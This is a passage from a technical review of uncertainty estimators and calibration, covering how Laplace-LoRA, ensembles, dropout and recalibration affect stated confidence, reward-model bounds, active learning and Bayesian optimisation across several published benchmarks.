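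The review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reports that the pretrained model's scores reduced the number of rounds needed to reach a target error by an average of 38% for energies and 28% for forces, compared with random selection. Committees gave less stable results, with an erratic trade-off between energies and forces. A second score, based on the pretrained network's internal activations instead of its gradients, also worked well, so the advantage may come as much from pretraining as from the Laplace-like formula.

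A follow-up, *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026), extended the gradient score to forces and tested it on a pool of 200,000 structures. Chepkasov and colleagues report that the version combining energies and forces had lower errors than the committees and took less computation per round. It also had the lowest errors on test structures containing materials missing from the training data.

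The follow-up's results on reactive chemistry suggest one reason why committees do worse. Active learning reduced the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, more than it reduced the average absolute error. The difference was especially large for committees, so much of their benefit may have come from labelling a few extreme structures. The model makes large errors on such structures, but labelling them may do little to improve its predictions for the typical structures that users care about.

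These results don't establish how well Laplace approximations would choose examples to label for language models. Outside research on reward models, no published trial seems to compare Laplace with an epinet, an ensemble and dropout on the same pretrained language model, with the same acquisition function and label budget. The image benchmarks test only the last-layer version, and the atomistic studies use a related score on a very different kind of data. Laplace-LoRA, which covers adapters throughout a language model, could rank candidates quite differently from either of these methods.

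## Tests of the same estimators as stated confidence

Most of the direct evidence about stated confidence in language models comes from benchmarks of Bayesian fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on questions with known answers, then compare its stated confidence with how often it is right. The benchmarks below test dropout, ensembles and Laplace approximations, but none includes an epinet.

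### Fine-tuned language models

Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 language models with LoRA and averaged each result over four random seeds. Their dropout method made ten passes at a dropout rate of 0.1, and their ensemble had ten separately trained adapters. Laplace-LoRA fitted a Gaussian around one trained adapter. They also tested a single ordinary adapter, with and without temperature scaling. The table gives ECE, then negative log-likelihood (NLL, in nats), for the 8-billion-parameter model.

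| Test | Single adapter | Dropout | Ensemble | Laplace-LoRA | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.079 / 0.83 | 0.079 / 0.84 | 0.065 / 0.64 | 0.429 / 0.85 | 0.028 / 0.28 |
| Winogrande, 640 training examples | 0.227 / 2.61 | 0.225 / 2.37 | 0.198 / 1.80 | 0.189 / 0.61 | 0.126 / 0.58 |
| Winogrande, 10,234 training examples | 0.053 / 0.36 | 0.053 / 0.36 | 0.052 / 0.36 | 0.023 / 0.34 | 0.058 / 0.37 |

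ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and each Winogrande question is a sentence with a gap to fill with one of two names. Dropout was barely better than the single adapter on either dataset. The ensemble did somewhat better than dropout. Laplace-LoRA had by far the worst ECE on ARC-Challenge but the best of the three estimators on Winogrande.

Laplace-LoRA was underconfident on ARC-Challenge. It answered 88% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 12 points of its 43-point ECE, and at least 30 points must come from underconfidence. Dropout's confidence was much closer to its accuracy on average, but the two methods had almost the same NLL because a few confident mistakes raise NLL about as much as low confidence on every question does.

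The reversal is even larger across model sizes. For a 14-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, ECE was 0.049 with the ensemble, 0.057 with dropout and 0.457 with Laplace-LoRA. For a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on only 160 Winogrande examples, it was 0.026 with Laplace-LoRA, 0.287 with the ensemble and 0.404 with dropout. But the small model was right only 55% of the time, and Laplace-LoRA's NLL of 0.687 is barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. It was well calibrated mainly because its confidence was low, like its accuracy.

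The training schedule probably exaggerated the differences on small datasets. Each run took 5,000 steps of four examples, so the model saw each example about 31 times in the 640-example Winogrande set but only about twice in the 10,234-example set. Repeating a few labels that often encourages overconfidence, which gives the Bayesian methods more to correct. Samplawski and colleagues found that the results of all the methods converged as the training set grew. They conclude that collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature is simpler for a developer who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier.

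Laplace-LoRA ranked higher on ECE in a second benchmark. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared dropout, an ensemble and Laplace-LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, with six tests on familiar kinds of questions and four on less familiar ones. The ensemble had lower ECE and NLL than dropout in all ten. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE of the three in eight, including ARC-Challenge, where it had done badly with Qwen3.

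But its NLL was often the highest. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 0.053 and an NLL of 1.04, compared with 0.066 and 0.38 for the ensemble. The Laplace figures are hard to reconcile. With 91% accuracy, an ECE of 0.053 means average confidence was at least 85%. An NLL of 1.04 would then require the model to give the true answer a probability of about 1 in 4,000 whenever it was wrong, but a Laplace approximation normally makes mistakes less confident. The two measures may come from different settings of the method, so this benchmark is better evidence about ensembles and dropout than about Laplace-LoRA.

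The ranking of the methods also changed when the models chose their own training data. Samplawski and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on 10,000 examples of a task that shows a graph and asks which of four formulas produced it. Laplace-LoRA had an NLL of 0.093, dropout 0.103 and the ensemble 0.132. They then ran active learning on the same task, starting with ten labels and adding the ten highest-scoring candidates each round, with BALD as the acquisition function for the Bayesian methods. The ensemble did well, while Laplace-LoRA did worse than the other Bayesian methods. They suspect that so few labels gave a poor estimate of the Hessian, so the cause may be the small training sets and not how Laplace-LoRA ranked candidates. In either case, Laplace-LoRA's score on the full dataset would have been a poor guide to its value for choosing which examples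 to label.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Users often ask questions unlike those in the training data, which is called distribution shift. Samplawski and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on subjects from the exam benchmark MMLU. The table again lists ECE, then NLL.

| Test questions | Dropout | Ensemble | Laplace-LoRA |
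|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (no shift) | 0.060 / 0.36 | 0.057 / 0.29 | 0.071 / 0.25 |
| MMLU chemistry | 0.178 / 1.08 | 0.164 / 0.99 | 0.098 / 0.78 |
| MMLU physics | 0.319 / 1.75 | 0.282 / 1.47 | 0.121 / 0.99 |

Laplace-LoRA had the worst ECE of the three on familiar questions and the best on chemistry and physics. Zhang and colleagues found the same order for physics with Llama, where ECE was 0.331 for dropout, 0.268 for the ensemble and 0.132 for Laplace-LoRA.

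This doesn't prove that Laplace-LoRA detected that the physics questions were unfamiliar. A method whose confidence is too low on every question will look better calibrated as the questions get harder, because its accuracy falls towards that confidence. The 14-billion-parameter model's results fit this explanation. Laplace-LoRA was right 95% of the time on OpenBookQA with an ECE of 0.152. Overconfidence can account for only about 5 of those 15 points, so most of the error must have been underconfidence. On physics its accuracy dropped to 68%, but its ECE stayed about the same, at 0.139.

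An experiment with corrupted images is ambiguous in the same way. Samplawski and colleagues added noise to medical scans and measured the entropy of wrong predictions. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the ordinary adapter's wrong predictions were still confident, while Laplace-LoRA's were much less so. But temperature scaling did about as well, even though it can't detect a corrupted image because it divides the logits by the same number for every input.

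### Reward models

A reward model's stated confidence is the probability it assigns to people preferring one response to another. *RewardUQ* compares an ensemble of 20 heads on a shared backbone, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout with 20 masks before the final layer, and a Bayesian linear head. The head ensemble is an epistemic network in the broad sense, but it has no fixed prior networks.

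*RewardUQ* turns the reward intervals $r \pm \beta u$ for two responses into bounds on the preference probability:

$$\sigma\bigl(r(y) - r(y') \pm \beta\,[u(y) + u(y')]\bigr).$$

If the rewards are 2 and 1, each with an uncertainty of 0.4, and $\beta = 1$, the predicted probability is 73% and the bounds are 55% and 86%. The formula assumes that the errors in the two rewards are as large as the intervals allow and point in opposite directions. If the errors tend to rise and fall together, the bounds are wider than necessary.

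The study measures the calibration of predicted probabilities with ECE and the calibration of the bounds with expected bound calibration error. The latter counts an upper bound as wrong only when the observed frequency is above it, and a lower bound as wrong only when the frequency is below it. A model can score well on either measure without being informative. Bounds of 0% and 100% can never be wrong, and because the evaluation includes every comparison in both orders, a model that always predicted 50% would have an ECE of zero.

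The main comparison therefore uses a "ranking score" that also rewards confident, correct predictions. The name refers to ranking the methods, so it has nothing to do with how well uncertainty ranks examples. Let $w$ be the share of comparisons that the model gets right, $CT$ the share that are confident (with reward intervals that don't overlap) and right, and $CF$ the share that are confident and wrong. The score is

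$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{w + \alpha(1-w)} - \frac{CF}{(1-w) + \alpha w}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the score depends only on the fraction of right answers that are confident and the fraction of wrong answers that are confident. At $\alpha = 1$, it is $CT - CF$, which gives more credit for accuracy. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha = 0.2$.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right. The example below shows how the score might change with the width of the intervals.

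| Intervals | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero width | 80 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Moderate width | 50 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Twice the moderate width | 20 | 1 | 0.21 |

Doubling every interval doesn't change how the responses rank by uncertainty, but here it more than halves the score, so the score tests scale and accuracy together. It also depends on the multiplier $\beta$, which the study fixed at 2 for the head ensemble and for dropout but at 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. Different values might have produced a different winner. The score is also a weak test for active learning because it ignores the order of the unconfident comparisons, which are the ones an acquisition function would usually choose from.

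The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They discarded any configuration with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound calibration error above 0.01, and chose the remaining configuration with the highest ranking score. They then tested the chosen configurations on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models, and repeated the training on two more datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The backbones had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the researchers ran the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on those with up to 4 billion because these methods took more computation.

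The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the head ensemble scored higher after training on UltraFeedback. Initialisation had a large effect, especially on methods with a fixed backbone. Backbones that other developers had already fine-tuned as reward models, on about 26 million preference pairs, gave more accurate predictions and more that were both confident and right. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the study attributes to overconfidence in the larger ones.

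All four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound calibration error below 0.01 on the two backbones examined in detail, which have 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Across the wider set of models, ECE usually stayed below 0.1, but the bound calibration error was less stable and rose sharply for the head ensemble on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter backbone, possibly because of overfitting. The smallest models' predictions clustered around 50%, which makes a low ECE easier to achieve.

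The researchers had already removed the configurations that failed the calibration thresholds, so the similar ECEs don't show that the four methods are naturally well calibrated. The removed configurations would also have been the most useful for testing whether poor calibration wastes labels. *RewardUQ* could not have tested this anyway, because it ran no active learning. It deliberately measured the estimates in isolation to avoid complications from later training.

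### Decisions that need the right size

The size of an uncertainty matters when a decision weighs it against something else, such as the penalty for a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and declining to answer scores 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering is worth $p - 4(1-p)$ on average, so it should answer only when $p$ is above 80%. Now suppose the model states 90% confidence on questions where it is right only 70% of the time. It will answer them all and lose an average of half a point per question.

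Some abstention rules need only a ranking of questions by uncertainty. For example, a developer can use the ranking to send the least certain tenth of questions to a human. But the developer can't tell from the ranking alone how many of the remaining answers will be wrong.

Error bars need the correct epistemic scale as well as predictive calibration. If errors are normally distributed, an interval of two standard deviations on either side covers about 95% of them, but only 68% if the standard deviation is estimated at half its true size. The scale is difficult to check for a reward model because nobody observes the true reward of a response. *RewardUQ* can only test its bounds against how often people prefer one response to another across groups of comparisons.

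A third use is to make a language model more cautious about uncertain rewards. A model trained to earn high rewards may learn to produce responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. *RewardUQ* calls this problem reward overoptimisation and lists two common remedies. Developers can discard responses with uncertain rewards, or subtract a penalty $\beta u$ from the reward $r$, where $u$ is the uncertainty. For example, one response might have $r = 3$ and $u = 1$, and another $r = 2.5$ and $u = 0.2$. With $\beta = 1$, the penalised rewards are 2.0 and 2.3, so training favours the second response. If the estimator halves both uncertainties, the penalised rewards become 2.5 and 2.4, and training wrongly favours the first.

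As with upper confidence bounds, the developer could double $\beta$ to compensate. But the language model's responses change during training, and the estimator may understate uncertainty by a different factor on the new responses. A $\beta$ that worked for the first responses might then be too small for later ones.

### Why recalibration needs representative labels

Many developers correct stated confidence after training. Temperature scaling, for example, chooses the single temperature that gives the lowest NLL on a labelled validation set, so it corrects the model's typical error on those examples. The correction carries over to users' questions only if the model makes similar errors on them, so the labelled examples must be representative. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Bayesian-LoRA* that fine-tuning often makes a pretrained language model's calibration worse, and that corrections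 after training often become less effective under distribution shift.

The Winogrande results suggest that even a fairly subtle mismatch between validation and test sets can matter. The dataset had no suitable validation set, so Samplawski and colleagues made one from 30,164 examples that appear only in its largest training set. For models trained on 10,234 examples, temperature scaling made both ECE and NLL slightly worse at all five model sizes. With 1.7 billion parameters, for example, ECE rose from 0.082 to 0.116. Chance is an unlikely explanation with so many validation labels. If the validation and test questions had been random samples from the same source, the fitted temperature should have done at least about as well as no correction. The most likely cause is that the two sets differed in difficulty or in some other way that affects confidence.

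A larger failure occurred on a logic task in which the same problem can appear either as a formula or as a circuit diagram drawn in text characters. Samplawski and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on formulas. Temperature scaling barely changed its ECE on new formulas, from 0.025 to 0.024, but on diagrams it raised ECE from 0.266 to 0.293 and NLL from 0.77 to 0.85. The fitted temperature presumably made the model slightly more confident, which suited the formulas but not the diagrams.

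The Bayesian estimators didn't solve the problem either. On the diagrams, NLL was 0.750 for dropout, 0.705 for the ensemble and 0.703 for Laplace-LoRA, all worse than the 0.693 for always saying 50%. All three had an accuracy of 61.3%, the same as the single adapter, which suggests they gave the same answer to nearly every diagram.

Recalibration can still help under shift if the model errs in the same direction on the new questions. A temperature fitted to OpenBookQA reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on physics from 0.310 to 0.169. But a developer without labels for the new questions can't know whether recalibration will help.

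### Calibration with actively chosen labels

Active learning creates this mismatch by design. An acquisition function selects the examples that look most informative, so the labelled set is not a random sample of the pool and may not represent what users will ask, even if the pool does so perfectly.

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 unlabelled examples. It is right on 90% of the 800 familiar examples and 40% of the 200 unfamiliar ones, so its overall accuracy is 80% and its stated confidence is calibrated. The ensemble members disagree more about the unfamiliar examples, so an acquisition function picks 80 of them and 20 familiar ones. The model is right on 50 of these 100. A developer who recalibrated on them would lower the stated confidence to 50%, making the model badly underconfident for ordinary users.

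Selection can distort training in a similar way. Choosing inputs doesn't change the correct probabilities for any input, so a sufficiently flexible model with enough labels could still learn them. But a model with few labels can't fit every kind of input equally well, and training gives more weight to the kinds that the acquisition function selected most often. This can make the model overconfident or underconfident, depending on the data.

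If the developer knows how likely each example was to be selected, weighting can correct the bias. In the example above, each unfamiliar input had a 40% chance of selection and each familiar one a 2.5% chance. Giving each label a weight of one over its chance of selection means that an unfamiliar label counts 2.5 times and a familiar one 40 times. The weighted accuracy is then

$$\frac{80 \times 2.5 \times 0.4 + 20 \times 40 \times 0.9}{80 \times 2.5 + 20 \times 40} = 0.8,$$

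which is the true figure. The price is a noisier estimate, because most of the weight falls on 20 labels. Its standard error is about 5.5 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 100 random labels, so the 100 chosen labels are about as informative about overall accuracy as 53 random ones.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, derived weights for a learner that picks examples one at a time and never picks the same one twice. Let *N* be the size of the pool, *M* the number of labels, $L_m$ the model's loss on the *m*-th example chosen, and $q_m$ the probability with which the selection rule picked that example from those remaining. Their estimate of the average loss over the whole pool is

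$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

When the learner makes its *m*-th choice, $N-m+1$ examples remain. Random selection would give each a probability of $1/(N-m+1)$, and every weight would equal 1. Suppose the learner chooses 100 examples to label from a pool of 1,000. The first example's weight is 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under random selection, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. The weights also equal 1 when annotators label the whole pool, since no selection bias remains. For any fixed model, the weighted loss is correct on average.

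The method works only if every remaining example has some chance of selection. Labelling the top *k* examples breaks this condition, because all the others have a probability of zero and no weight can represent them. Randomised selection can satisfy it, as the soft-rank rule from Kirsch and colleagues does by giving every example a chance. However, the power rule they recommend for BALD never draws an example with a score of zero, so it could leave part of the pool unrepresented.

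Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and his co-authors found that their weights could help simple models such as linear regression, but that the bias could be useful when training large neural networks on few labels. Such networks overfit, which makes the training loss too low, while selecting difficult examples tends to make it too high. The two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the result worse.

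The weights are better suited to recalibration, since fitting a single temperature carries little risk of overfitting. But the developer still can't recalibrate on the labels that trained the model. The model has already fit those examples, so its confidence on them looks more justified than it would on new ones, and weighting doesn't correct for this.

A simpler remedy is to set aside a random sample before active learning begins, label it, and never use it for training or selection. The developer can fit a temperature on one part of this held-out set and check the result on the other. This method needs no selection probabilities, so it works even with top-*k* selection. The sample should come from the questions that users will ask, because a random sample from the pool will be unrepresentative if the pool is.

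However, these labels don't directly improve the model. With 200 random labels, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, which may be enough to detect serious overconfidence but is too imprecise for a detailed calibration curve. If the labels were split into ten groups of 20, the measured accuracy of a group whose true accuracy is 80% would differ from the model's confidence by about 7 points on average, even if the model were perfectly calibrated. A small held-out set can therefore support a simple correction, but many well-calibrated models would fail a low ECE threshold, such as the 0.05 in *RewardUQ*, by chance.

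## Experiments that recalibrate uncertainty before selecting data

If poor calibration wastes labels, correcting a model's uncertainty before it selects examples should reduce that waste. Testing this directly avoids a weakness of the head-to-head trials, where changing the estimator changed accuracy, calibration and ranking at once. But many corrections also change the candidates' ranking, so a gain or loss could come from the new ranking. An experiment isolates the effect of the uncertainty's scale only if its correction preserves the ranking.

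### Dirichlet calibration on CIFAR-10

*Report on using Dirichlet calibration for active learning* describes a test by the developers of Baal, an open-source active-learning library. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 labels and adding 100 per step. At each step, they added a linear layer to the end of the trained network and fitted only that layer on a held-out set. They hoped the corrected probabilities would reduce the need for methods such as dropout, which they thought often did no better than random selection when labels were scarce.

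One version of the experiment used the uncalibrated network to select the next examples, and the other used the calibrated network. In both, the developers calibrated the final network before measuring its loss, so any difference in loss had to come from the selected examples or chance. They tried this with entropy and with BALD, using 20 dropout passes.

Calibration lowered the loss throughout the run, but using the calibrated network to select examples brought no improvement under either acquisition function. BALD was still the better of the two.

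The extra layer can reorder candidates, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Unlike a temperature, the layer can shift one class's logits relative to another's. Suppose there are two classes and the layer subtracts 1 from the gap between their logits. An image with a gap of 0 starts with an entropy of 0.69 nats, and an image with a gap of 1 starts with 0.58. After the shift, the gaps are −1 and 0, so the two entropies swap.

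The result is still informative, because neither the better probabilities nor any reordering of examples reduced the number of labels needed. But the evidence comes from learning curves for one network on one dataset, so a small reduction could have gone unnoticed. The developers added the method to their library anyway because they thought annotators would find a model with more nuanced predictions easier to trust.

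### Materials unlike the training data

Calibration is usually worst on unfamiliar inputs, so a correction might help more when the pool differs from the original training data. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on materials in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be*. They trained ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a material as a graph of atoms and bonds, to predict formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and bandgap (which determines how well a material conducts electricity).

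They removed every compound containing fluorine from the training data and used those compounds as the unfamiliar set, then repeated the experiment with iron. ALIGNN's average error on formation energy rose much more for fluorine, from 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds to 1.091 on fluorine compounds. For iron, the error rose from 0.037 to 0.064.

Dale and colleagues mainly estimated uncertainty as the standard deviation across five networks trained from different seeds. For a second estimate, they perturbed the weights of a single network, kept the versions that still had a low loss, fitted a normal distribution to them and sampled more networks from it. Like a Laplace approximation, this method explores only the neighbourhood of one solution.

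They tried two ways to recalibrate, both fitted only to errors on familiar compounds. The simpler one replaces each standard deviation $\sigma$ with $a\sigma + b$, choosing *a* and *b* to minimise

$$\sum_x \left[\ln\bigl(a\sigma(x)+b\bigr)^2 + \frac{R(x)^2}{\bigl(a\sigma(x)+b\bigr)^2}\right],$$

where $R(x)$ is the prediction error. The first term penalises wide uncertainties and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty. As long as *a* is positive, every candidate keeps its rank, so this correction does isolate scale.

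The alternative was a small neural network that takes the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the prediction as inputs. It can give different uncertainties to two compounds with the same $\sigma$, so it can reorder the pool.

For the active-learning runs, Dale and colleagues put four-fifths of the unfamiliar compounds in the pool, about 870 with fluorine and 653 with iron. They added between 5% and 100% of the pool to the training data, most uncertain first, and measured the error on the remaining fifth of the unfamiliar compounds. They ran everything with five seeds.

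The linear correction gave almost the same learning curves as no correction, as expected for a change that preserves the ranking of uncertainties. The neural calibrator nearly eliminated miscalibration on familiar compounds when predicting formation energy without fluorine, but it didn't reduce the number of labels needed either. On that task, random selection did at least as well as every uncertainty-based method until a fifth of the pool was in the training set. For the bandgaps of fluorine compounds, no method beat random selection. The ensemble did somewhat better than random selection on iron compounds, with or without the linear correction, but the error bars overlapped. Random forests and boosted decision trees gave broadly similar results, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks.

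These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which attributes the failure to uncalibrated uncertainty. Miscalibration can't be the cause if every uncertainty is wrong by the same factor, because a shared factor doesn't change which compounds the rule selects. It could be the cause if the ensemble is far too confident about some fluorine compounds and only slightly too confident about others. But that would be a ranking error, and a calibrator fitted to familiar compounds has no data from which to learn how to correct it.

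Dale and colleagues similarly write in their discussion that calibration can't correct a poor uncertainty estimate. Where calibration made selection worse, they think it moved the most uncertain compounds down the list in favour of more typical ones. They never fitted a calibrator to errors on the fluorine compounds, because that would have revealed labels the learner was supposed to request. So the experiment doesn't show whether a flexible correction fitted to those errors would help.

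### Selecting the worst-calibrated examples first

*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* provides the best experimental case for calibration. Its acquisition function, CUSAL, selects data by estimated calibration error first and by uncertainty second. The rationale is that a network may be badly overconfident on some images but not on others, which would make its confidence a poor guide to which labels would help. The learner should therefore fix the worst-calibrated regions before relying on that confidence.

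The learner can't measure calibration on unlabelled images directly, so CUSAL estimates it from labelled images with similar predictions. Write $h(x)$ for the network's list of class probabilities, $y_i$ for the label of example *i* (1 for the true class and 0 for the others), and $k$ for a weight that is large when two predictions are alike. The score of a candidate is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\sum_i k\bigl(h(x), h(x_i)\bigr)\, y_i}{\sum_i k\bigl(h(x), h(x_i)\bigr)} - h(x) \right\rVert_1.$$

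If the network gives a candidate an 80% chance of being a 7, but only half of the labelled images with similar predictions were 7s, that class adds 0.3 to the score.

The table gives accuracy and ECE at the end of each run, averaged over ten seeds. BADGE picks a varied batch of examples whose labels would probably change the network a lot. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10-LT is a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are much rarer than others.

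| Dataset | CUSAL | BALD | BatchBALD | BADGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.9% / 0.030 | 95.5% / 0.031 | – | 95.7% / 0.032 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.9% / 0.165 | 80.8% / 0.175 | – | 80.3% / 0.186 |
| SVHN | 90.1% / 0.081 | 88.9% / 0.092 | – | 89.6% / 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.0% / 0.261 | 65.9% / 0.272 | – | 67.0% / 0.270 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | 65.0% / 0.262 | 62.8% / 0.293 | 63.1% / 0.285 | 64.6% / 0.275 |
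| ImageNet | 61.0% / 0.223 | 60.5% / 0.232 | 60.7% / 0.230 | 60.8% / 0.228 |

CUSAL had the lowest ECE on every dataset and the highest accuracy on all but CIFAR-10, where it tied with BADGE. The margins were small but consistent, and they can save a fair number of labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, CUSAL reached 80.6% accuracy with 770 labels, while BADGE reached 80.3% with 1,020.

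CUSAL uses an estimate of calibration error as a new score for selecting images, rather than recalibrating the network's predictions. The new score reorders the candidates by design. All the methods train their networks in the same way, so CUSAL's gain has to come from which images it selects.

The ECE figures also don't show that CUSAL made the networks less confident. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For both CUSAL and BALD, this sum is about 98% on SVHN and 93% on CIFAR-10, so CUSAL's networks were about as confident as BALD's but more accurate. An ECE of 0.26 is also very poor calibration, so these runs provide little evidence about how a well-calibrated network would select data.

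CUSAL's score may reflect how unusual a prediction is as much as how miscalibrated it is. The demonstration code printed with the paper estimates calibration from the same labelled images that trained the network. A network usually predicts its own training labels with high confidence, so a candidate with a 99% prediction resembles many labelled images that the network gets right. Its estimated error is therefore close to zero, even if the network is often wrong about new images at that confidence. A candidate whose prediction is split evenly between two classes may resemble no labelled image, in which case the weights used in the code give it a score of 1, well above that of a typical confident image.

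Two of the paper's other results fit this reading. On Fashion-MNIST, selecting by estimated calibration error alone did worse than also using uncertainty to break ties. Exact ties between continuous scores should be rare, but the tie-breaker could still matter if many unusual candidates have nearly the same score. On CIFAR-10-LT, adding a clustering step to make each batch more varied raised CUSAL's accuracy from 65.0% to 66.5%, a bigger gain than its lead over BADGE.

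The paper also includes an experiment meant to show that miscalibration does harm. The researchers multiplied each image's logits by a separate random number, and selection by lowest confidence became less accurate on MNIST. But separate multipliers also change how the images rank by confidence. With two classes, multiplying logit gaps of 1 and 2 by 3 and 1 gives 3 and 2, which reverses their order. The experiment therefore shows that adding noise to the ranking wastes labels, which was not in dispute. Using one multiplier for every image would have come closer to testing the effect of scale.

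A comparison with ordinary recalibration has a different flaw. The researchers trained on 80% of the MNIST labels and used the other 20% to fit a temperature before each selection. Accuracy and ECE were both much worse than with CUSAL. They attribute the lower accuracy to the lost training data, which is probably right, but it means the comparison can't show whether temperature scaling itself helped or hurt selection. A network trained on the same 80% without temperature scaling would have been the right control. (Even then, temperature scaling can reorder candidates when there are ten classes.)

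The theoretical guarantee depends on an assumption that may not hold after retraining. The guarantee is that if the retrained network has an average calibration error of at most $\epsilon$ on the examples just selected, its average error on the rest of the pool is also at most $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the selected examples have the highest errors. They did under the old network, but retraining can reduce the errors on those examples and leave the others unchanged.

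CUSAL makes a good case that a different ranking can beat BALD and BADGE, but it isn't evidence that scaling uncertainty estimates correctly reduces the number of labels needed.

### Bayesian optimisation

The scale of the uncertainty estimates is more likely to matter when a rule weighs uncertainty against something else. The standard example is Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the input that maximises or minimises an unknown function when each evaluation is slow or expensive. For example, it can search for the training settings that give a neural network the lowest error. A surrogate model predicts the function's value at every input, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and an acquisition function uses both to choose the next input to evaluate. The usual measure of failure is regret, which here means the gap between the best value found and the true optimum.

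A common choice is expected improvement. When maximising, with $f^+$ as the best value so far,

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \bigl(\mu(x) - f^+\bigr)\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma(x)\,\phi(Z), \qquad Z = \frac{\mu(x)-f^+}{\sigma(x)},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. As with upper confidence bounds, doubling every standard deviation can change which candidate the rule picks, even though the ranking by uncertainty stays the same.

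Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*, ran the largest test of whether calibration matters here. They compared four surrogates: Gaussian processes, deep ensembles, random forests and mean-field Bayesian neural networks, which learn a separate mean and variance for each weight. They ran each surrogate 1,000 times on standard test functions with one to ten inputs. Each run began with 10 random evaluations, and expected improvement chose the next 90. They measured calibration error as the mean squared gap between nominal and actual frequencies at 20 probability levels.

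Across all the surrogates, worse calibration went with higher regret, with a correlation of 0.28. But within each type of model, the correlation was close to zero or negative. It was 0.02 for Gaussian processes, 0.07 for ensembles, −0.04 for random forests and −0.23 for mean-field networks, whose worse-calibrated runs did slightly better. The overall correlation arose because the mean-field networks, which did worse than random search, had both the worst calibration and the highest regret.

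The weak correlations between calibration and regret within model types need careful interpretation, because Gaussian processes and ensembles nearly always got close to the optimum, which left little variation in regret for calibration to explain. Foldager and colleagues ran two experiments that changed calibration, which provide better evidence.

In one experiment, researchers recalibrated the surrogate model during the search. They left out each evaluated point in turn, predicted it from the rest, and fitted an increasing curve mapping predicted probabilities to observed frequencies.

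| Surrogate | Calibration error without and with recalibration | Final regret without and with recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.017, 0.012 | 0.0013, 0.0012 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.024, 0.017 | 0.0022, 0.0038 |
| Random forest | 0.039, 0.014 | 0.032, 0.040 |
| Mean-field network | 0.119, 0.078 | 0.561, 0.586 |

Calibration improved for every surrogate, but regret stayed about the same or rose slightly. All four surrogates predict normal distributions, so applying one recalibration curve to all their probabilities multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor and shifts each mean by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. Recalibration therefore doesn't change how candidates rank by uncertainty, though it can change how they rank by expected improvement.

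In the other experiment, which is the cleanest test of scale, Foldager and colleagues multiplied every standard deviation by a constant between 0.01 and 100 throughout the search. All the surrogates were best calibrated with a constant above 1, so they had been somewhat overconfident. Yet Gaussian processes and ensembles had the lowest regret with no adjustment. Small changes made little difference, and regret rose quickly only once the calibration error passed about 0.08, which corresponds to a typical gap of 28 percentage points between nominal and actual frequencies. At the same calibration error, overconfident surrogates usually did better than underconfident ones, probably because very wide uncertainties outweigh the predicted means and make expected improvement behave almost like random search.

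The scale of the uncertainty estimates therefore matters in Bayesian optimisation only when it is badly wrong. This makes it less plausible that moderate errors in scale waste many labels when a rule uses uncertainty only to rank candidates. Rules such as BatchBALD depend on scale in a different way and could be more sensitive to such errors.

### Why other researchers found gains

Deshpande and Kuleshov (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization*. They used a Gaussian process as the surrogate and, in most tests, a second Gaussian process to adjust its standard deviations. The second model need not be an increasing function, so their correction might change how candidates rank by uncertainty as well as rescale the standard deviations.

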